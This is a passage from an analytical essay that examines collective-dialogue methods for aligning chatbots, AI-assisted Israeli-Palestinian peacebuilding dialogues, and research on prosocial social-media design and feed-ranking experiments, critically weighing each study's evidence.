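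OpenAI has since released about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, combining those criteria with the ready-made ones that participants rated. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe a full version, which keeps criteria that contradict one another, and a core version, which keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the sample. In a follow-up, 982 people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

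The public's role is still advisory. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), public feedback is one of several sources of changes, and staff from across the company approve the final text.

### Separating values from predictions

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), which Schirch co-wrote with six others, objects to asking people to rate finished answers, the method OpenAI's survey later used. It gives the example of Alice, who is rating a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, so she prefers the reply she thinks will help most, but she has no medical training and may well be wrong. Her rating mixes a value, which she is entitled to, with a prediction that an expert could make better. Two people who want the same thing can also give opposite ratings because they expect different results, which hides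 their agreement.

The paper's solution is to divide the work between the public and experts. The public sets objectives, which include outcomes to bring about or avoid and values to respect in the process. Experts write rules that they predict will achieve these objectives. This puts into practice the 2023 proposal that people should judge effects, except that experts now do most of the predicting.

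Konya and colleagues tested the idea on three kinds of mental-health query: requests for information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 Americans joined a first dialogue, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements with the highest max-min agreement. Seven mental-health experts revised the objectives in a two-hour workshop. About 300 more members of the public then voted on them, and the team kept only those with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every group.

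Support for the final sets of objectives was between 96% and 98% overall, and at least 92% in every group. Konya and colleagues contrast this with 76% support for an earlier policy on mental health, and suspect the difference came from separating values from predictions. They conclude that objectives are easier to agree on than policies.

There are two less flattering explanations. The first is the filter, since the same cut-off would have removed most of the 2023 medical guidelines, in which only four of the eleven clauses had more than 75% support. The 76% is probably the figure for the single clause on mental health in those guidelines, so it is a weak basis for comparison. The second is that broad objectives are easy to endorse. Nearly everyone wants a person in crisis to survive, but people disagree about what to give up for it, for example whether a chatbot should press a frightened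 user to call a helpline when the user has asked it not to.

The rest of the method turns the objectives into a score:

1. The experts settle on between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of query.
2. For each rule and objective, the team takes the share of experts who think the rule would help and subtracts the share who think it would hurt. The average over all the objectives is the rule's weight.
3. A language model, GPT-4o, grades how well an answer keeps to each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it).
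4. The answer's score is the weighted average of these grades:

score = Σ (grade on rule r × weight of rule r) / Σ (weight of rule r).

If an answer follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, its score is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

As a test, mental-health experts rated 65 chatbot answers against the objectives. The automated scores had a correlation of 0.841 with their ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. When experts rated one answer positively and another negatively, the automated score would rank the positive one higher about 96% of the time. This is strong agreement, though Konya and colleagues acknowledge that 65 answers is a small sample. The test also shows only that the score reproduces expert opinion, because nobody measured whether the higher-scoring answers helped users.

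The weakest link is between the rules and the objectives. The weights averaged 0.35, so for a typical rule and objective, the experts who expected the rule to help outnumbered those who expected it to hurt by about a third of the panel. Some of this weakness is harmless, since a rule about emergencies doesn't need to serve every objective. But the near-unanimous public support was for the objectives, and it would be a mistake to treat it as support for the rules.

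The formula also weights all the objectives equally, although the public vote ranked them. When a rule helps one objective and hurts another, the two effects cancel out, even if the public cares far more about the first. Konya and colleagues leave conflicts within the public's will to future work.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The third trial took place from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. More than 100 peacebuilders took part in dialogues organised with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society groups. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe their report, *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, as a case study, not research. They were trying to help and had little opportunity for controlled experiments. Schirch was again one of seven authors.

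Because trust was so low, the organisers started with separate dialogues rather than a joint meeting. They spoke first with Israeli Jews, then with Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and then with Palestinian citizens of Israel, who might not identify fully with either of the other groups. The first group had to take part without any encouraging news from the other side, and the organisers decided that this should be the Israeli Jews because of the imbalance of power.

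Each group named red lines it would not cross and red lines it would not accept the other side crossing. Some of these matched. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. Konya and colleagues report that sharing such results helped restore some trust before the joint dialogue.

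Israeli Jews had made justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 a red line. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the results, some worried that this would also rule out discussing why the attack happened. After talking it through, they agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while explaining it meant analysing its causes, and that only justifying it was off limits. This was the most useful distinction to emerge, and a mediator would recognise it, but no ranking formula would have produced it.

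#### Two ways of finding bridges

About 120 people joined the final dialogue, in Hebrew, Arabic and English, with machine translation of each statement as it came in. The team used two bridging methods. Max-min agreement is vulnerable to wrong predictions about small groups, so they added the model behind Community Notes, the feature on the social media platform X that attaches users' corrections to posts. It predicts each vote as

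v̂(s, p) ≈ μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s.

Here v̂(s, p) is person p's predicted vote on statement s, where 1 means agree and −1 means disagree. The term μ is the general tendency to agree, i_p is how readily this person agrees, and i_s is how much the statement appeals to people regardless of their side. The last term, which covers the division between the sides, multiplies the person's position f_p by the statement's position f_s. This product raises the prediction when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. A computer finds the values that best fit the votes, without being told who belongs to which group.

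Suppose that μ and i_p are zero and that two voters stand at 1 and −1. A statement with i_s = 0.2 and f_s = 0.7 gets predictions of 0.9 and −0.5, so it pleases one side and annoys the other. A statement with i_s = 0.6 and f_s = 0 gets 0.6 from both. The team looked for statements close to the point where f_s = 0 and i_s = 2, which means wide appeal and no slant. The first statement is about 1.9 away from that point and the second is 1.4 away. The team put forward statements that did well on either method.

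GPT-4 condensed these statements into a few clear ones, a job that the authors say can take negotiators months and here took hours. Native speakers checked the wording, and representatives of each side approved the list. Everyone then voted on every statement, with no predicted votes. These are the ten that the team published, with the level of agreement in the group that agreed least:

| To world leaders | Lowest agreement | To people in the region | Lowest agreement |
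|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% | Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |
| An international fund to lay the ground for a full solution | 93% | Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% |
| Include civil society in peace talks | 94% | Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
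| An international coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | A regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

ALLMEP put the first five into a joint letter for its lobbying. When participants ranked them, the ceasefire and hostage demand was the clear priority.

#### How far the agreement goes

The participants had already chosen to work for peace, so Konya and colleagues warn against reading the results as the views of Israelis or Palestinians in general, who may be much further apart. They wanted a representative sample, but the West Bank and Gaza have no online survey panel, and movement restrictions and fear of surveillance keep people from taking part. They propose drafting statements online with a diverse group and holding the final vote by telephone and in person. The groups were also small. About 120 people were divided among three groups, so a couple of votes in the smallest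 could change a result by five percentage points.

The team published only results that were useful for advocacy or showed common ground, and no figures for individual groups, so that nobody could use them to stir up division. This is a sensible precaution in a war, but it means outsiders can't see which statements failed, or by how much.

Several of the ten are hard to disagree with, and Konya and colleagues acknowledge that bridging may favour bland statements. The main exception is the demand to end occupation and settlement expansion. Its score of 84% is the lowest in the table, but still remarkable given that it commits Israeli participants to a position many of their compatriots reject. The list does not mention borders, Jerusalem or refugees.

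Konya and colleagues propose two ways to get further. One is to measure how concrete each statement is and look for statements that are both concrete and widely supported. The other is to have a language model propose packages of concessions, which participants would criticise, revise and vote on. As in most peace agreements, no single part of a package would need to be popular with everyone. None of the three trials tested such a package.

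## Redesigning social media to reduce division

The three trials reached only people who agreed to take part. Far more people argue about politics on Facebook, X and WhatsApp, whose designers had other aims. Schirch argues that governments should regulate how companies design these platforms.

### How platforms worsen conflict

Schirch edited *Social Media Impacts on Conflict and Democracy* (2021), which contains case studies from 13 countries. Its subtitle, *The Techtonic Shift*, is her term for how people's use of technology is worsening existing threats to democracy and peace. In *Social Media Impacts on Conflict Dynamics* (2020), a synthesis of ten of the cases, she describes three layers of causes.

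Schirch describes three factors that contribute to division on social media. The first is digital communication, which is fast and cheap, reaches millions of people and has no editors. The second is the business model. Most popular platforms sell advertising, so they profit from holding people's attention, and their algorithms often seem to amplify hate speech and conspiracy theories because such material keeps people watching. The third is a society's existing problems, such as ethnic divisions or distrust of the press. Schirch borrows the journalist Ezra Klein's description of social media as an "accelerant" of division, not its main cause.

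Spandana Singh's account of the Indian case shows how these layers combine. A video of two men on a motorcycle snatching a child spread on WhatsApp and convinced people that kidnappers were at large in Indian cities. Someone had edited it from a Pakistani public-service advertisement against kidnapping. Between July 2017 and July 2018, messages like this fuelled 69 reported attacks on suspected abductors, in which 33 people died and at least 99 were injured. Singh points to falling trust in the media, inexperienced internet users, a history of caste and communal violence, and apps built for rapid sharing.

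WhatsApp has no ranked feed, so no algorithm promoted the video. Easy forwarding was the design feature that mattered. The case therefore supports Schirch's general claim that design affects conflict, but not the more familiar account in which an algorithm shows people content that outrages them in order to sell advertisements.

The ten cases can't show how much of the violence or division social media caused. Schirch reports rising polarization in eight of the ten countries, but local journalists wrote the cases, and she had asked them for examples of disinformation and hate speech, so it is not surprising that they found harm. She acknowledges this limit in the 2020 report, writing that there is "no direct causal link" between social media and violent conflict or polarization and calling the research exploratory.

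### Regulating design instead of content

In February 2023 Schirch and others launched the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion at a San Francisco conference of technologists and peacebuilders. Her co-chairs were Lena Slachmuijlder of the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground and Ravi Iyer of the University of Southern California, who had worked at Meta for more than four years. The council lists 77 members and 16 founding organisations. It promotes *prosocial design*, which means designing platforms to encourage trust, cooperation and problem solving as well as to reduce harm.

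Most regulation of social media concerns content. Germany, for example, required large platforms to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours or risk a fine of up to €50 million. In *Toward Prosocial Tech Design Governance* (December 2023), the three co-chairs, Schirch, Slachmuijlder and Iyer, give two reasons why this isn't enough. Moderators can't keep up, and by some estimates Facebook removes only 3 to 5% of hate speech in the United States. Removing posts is also divisive, because some political camps break the rules more often than others and so lose more posts.

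Design rules avoid some of this trouble because they can apply to everyone, whatever they say. They can also give people options they currently lack. Schirch and colleagues argue that if a platform has a button for sharing a post but no way to mark a point of agreement, users will share more than they agree. In *The case for prosocial tech design governance* (2025), Schirch compares such rules to building codes and proposes that companies assess an algorithm's social effects before releasing it, as property developers do with environmental impact.

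By 2025 Schirch was writing, with little of her earlier hedging about causation, that harms "stem from deliberate design choices that prioritize profit". Some individual designs have had good experimental support since 2020, but her broader claim goes further than the experiments described below can show.

### The Blueprint's five tiers

The Council's main publication is Schirch's *Blueprint on Prosocial Tech Design Governance* (2025). Schirch is its named author, but it draws on workshops with more than 450 people and on contributions from ten other members of the Council. It sorts prosocial designs into five tiers:

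| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimum standards | Safety, privacy and control for users | People can turn off infinite scroll and autoplay, which are off by default for minors |
| 2. Simple interface changes | Cues and small obstacles that encourage better behaviour | A limit on how widely users can forward a message |
| 3. Prosocial algorithms | What the platform shows and recommends | A feed that favours posts on which opposing groups agree |
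| 4. Advanced designs for social cohesion | Platforms built for public decisions and dialogue | A tool that shows participants where they have misjudged the other side's views |
| 5. Middleware | Outside services that sit between users and a platform | A filter from an independent company that puts verified news first |

The tiers are ordered roughly by how much they would cost the platforms. Schirch expects the first two to leave the advertising business intact. The third may reduce the engagement that advertisers pay for, and the fourth needs public or private funding instead of advertising. The fifth lets users, rather than the platform, choose the algorithm, so it would probably require a law forcing large companies to open their systems to outsiders.

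Even the first tier would have companies change the core of their products. As a starting point, Schirch recommends nine standards from Iyer's centre, one of which is to stop ranking posts by viewing time, comments and shares, and to rank them by what users consider good quality, especially on sensitive topics.

The evidence for the second tier is fairly good but narrow. Schirch cites research finding that WhatsApp's limits on forwarding, which had helped spread the Indian rumours, reduced the spread of false news without infringing free speech. In another study, people were more willing to engage with opposing political views when they could click "Respect" instead of "Like". The company OpenWeb tested automatic warnings on 50,000 users who were about to post offensive comments. About a third of those warned edited their comment, and just over half of these edits were acceptable, so roughly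 18% of the people who saw the warning made their comment acceptable. These studies measured people's behaviour on a platform, which is easier to change than their opinions of their opponents.

#### Law and markets

To make companies adopt the tiers, Schirch proposes making the first one compulsory and having an independent non-profit certify the others, much as LEED certifies green buildings. Governments would require outside audits and stop companies from suing researchers for collecting public data responsibly. Competition law would give smaller platforms a chance to compete, and public grants and contracts would help fund them.

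The boldest proposal is to make platforms pay for the division they cause, through liability, compulsory insurance or a tax on their "polarization footprint", an idea from Build Up. The tax resembles the one on misaligned AI systems in the 2023 alignment paper, and both have the same difficulty, which is that someone has to measure what is being taxed.

Schirch suggests several measures, but some could reward the wrong behavior. One counts how often people engage with others across identity lines, so a vicious argument between a Democrat and a Republican would register as a success. Others track public sentiment about government and how often users write words such as "fair" or "corrupt". A platform could improve its score on these by hiding reports of corruption. The measures may be useful to researchers as diagnostic tools, but a tax based on them would give companies a strong reason to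 manipulate them.

Legislators have adopted parts of this programme. Britain's design code for children led platforms to limit contact with strangers, and Utah's Digital Choice Act requires platforms to let users move their data and communicate across services, which is part of what middleware needs. Schirch and colleagues add that requiring companies to assess their own design risks has not been especially effective, which favours the independent audits she proposes over impact assessments that companies carry out themselves.

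Her lab at Notre Dame is also building open-source tools that use language models to support civic discussion.

### Testing five new feeds

The best test of the third tier so far is Stray, Baker and colleagues' *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). Schirch is one of its 44 authors. She was one of 15 judges who assessed competing proposals for new feeds, while other researchers built the feeds and analysed the data.

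The team did not need the platforms' permission because participants installed a browser extension. It intercepted posts from Facebook, Reddit and X and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared on screen. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five new feeds. The outcome of most interest was *affective polarization*, which is dislike of people in the opposing political camp rather than disagreement over policy.

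| Feed | What it changed | Effect on affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative praising a Democrat | Not significant |
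| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five feeds, affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. Part of the measure asks people to rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly they feel towards each party's members. The average effect would narrow a 60-point gap between the two ratings to 58.5. The gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the reduction is equivalent to about two and a half years of growth. Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. They also became slightly more trusting of people in general, but the feeds had no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for political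 violence, well-being or knowledge of the news.

This effect is small and could plausibly be due to chance. It passes the usual 5% significance threshold but not the stricter 1% one, and the team had registered ten main outcomes in advance. All five feeds moved polarization in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, although all five were compared with the same control group. Stronger evidence comes from earlier experiments with similar results. Piccardi and colleagues narrowed the gap by 2.1 points by moving hostile political posts lower in X feeds for ten days. In another experiment, subscribing to news outlets from the other side narrowed it by about 1 point.

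#### Which feeds worked

Diverse Approval was the feed closest to the bridging methods in Schirch's other work. A language model estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would find each post. The team applied max-min agreement to these estimates instead of to votes, so a post with estimates of 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans was excluded, while one with 3 and 4 could be included.

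The feed had no significant effect of its own. Bridging may not be the reason, because the team did not systematically check the model's predictions, and an experiment with about 1,400 people in each group could easily miss an effect this small. Still, the best feed experiment gives little direct support to bridging by predicted agreement.

The two feeds that had significant effects are hard to interpret. Lowering toxic posts seems to have helped, but the feeds with and without this feature did not differ significantly. Add News was meant to teach people about current affairs but apparently did not, so it is unclear why it reduced polarization.

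#### Why Meta's experiments found nothing

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, run with Meta's cooperation, had no detectable effect on polarization. Researchers showed people fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources, no political advertisements, or posts in chronological order. These changes depended on where a post came from or when it appeared. Piccardi and colleagues, like the new toxicity feed, targeted posts by their content, which may be why they did better. The findings may not conflict, since an experiment can easily miss an effect as small as 0.03 standard deviations.

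Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its feed for everyone, for three reasons. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarized users also share less polarizing material, so their friends would see less of it. Finally, politicians, journalists and influencers write what the algorithm rewards, so a different algorithm might change what they write. The first reason is solid. The other two are plausible, but an experiment that changes feeds for a scattered few thousand people cannot test them, and influencers might learn to make divisive posts that a classifier wrongly labels compassionate.

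### Objections to prosocial design

Someone has to decide what counts as prosocial, and in the feed experiment it was researchers, using classifiers. One feed demoted moral outrage, which is common in insults but also in protests against injustice. Another filtered out posts that a language model rated as conspiratorial. The definition of conspiratorial included posts that reflect "a lack of social trust", so the feed might also filter out an accurate report of police corruption.

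Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. Schirch acknowledges in the Blueprint that definitions of "prosocial" may reflect dominant values and marginalize dissent, particularly in authoritarian countries, and that Western designs may not suit the Global South. She proposes public deliberation and designs that vary with context. Middleware is probably a better answer, because people who dislike one definition could choose another. Existing feeds also need to be justified, since ranking by engagement isn't neutral either.

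Free expression is most at risk when a government decides. Schirch's own case studies are the best evidence of this. In eight of the ten countries, governments had proposed social media laws that would limit free speech, and Egypt's 2018 cybercrime law subjected personal accounts with more than 5,000 followers to censorship. Rules that don't depend on what people say, such as limits on forwarding or a switch for autoplay, are much harder to abuse than a duty to demote divisive posts. This is a good reason to make the first tier compulsory and leave the third voluntary.

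Whether platforms adopt the new feeds voluntarily depends on how much the change would cost them. People using the feeds spent about 19 more seconds a day on X, but 22 fewer on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit. Stray and colleagues conclude that economic trade-offs do not rule out healthier algorithms. That conclusion is fair for X but less so for Facebook, where small losses add up across billions of users. People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. One of these was among the two feeds that clearly reduced polarization.

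Platform owners' politics may be an obstacle as well as profit. In an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, Schirch (2025) accuses Elon Musk of changing X's algorithm to favour right-wing content and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg of removing barriers to right-wing propaganda. If she is right, evidence that bridging costs little won't persuade owners who want their platforms to favour one side. They would need outside pressure, but her essay also describes political leaders and platform owners as allies, which would make regulation in the United States less likely.

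#### After the public feed

The most recent objection comes from the Prosocial Design Network, a founding member of the Council. In *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026), it asks whether its field is still studying the right thing. According to Meta, people spend only 7% of their time on Instagram and 17% on Facebook looking at posts from friends or accounts they follow. They spend most of the rest watching recommended videos. Conversation has moved to group chats and, increasingly, chatbots, which 52% of American adults said they used in 2025. The Network warns that lessons from public platforms may be irrelevant or even harmful in these spaces.

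Video is a particular problem for the feed experiment because the extension worked only on text and left videos and photos without captions in place. The evidence for prosocial ranking may therefore be becoming dated, but the case for it may be getting stronger, because a company that chooses nearly everything its users watch has more influence over them than one that reorders their friends' posts.

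Algorithms have little to rank in private chats, but the killings in India began with private messages. Limits on forwarding work even when the company can't read what people send. For chatbots, the design question is what the assistant should say, as it was in the first collective dialogue trial. None of the Blueprint's five tiers directly covers that question.
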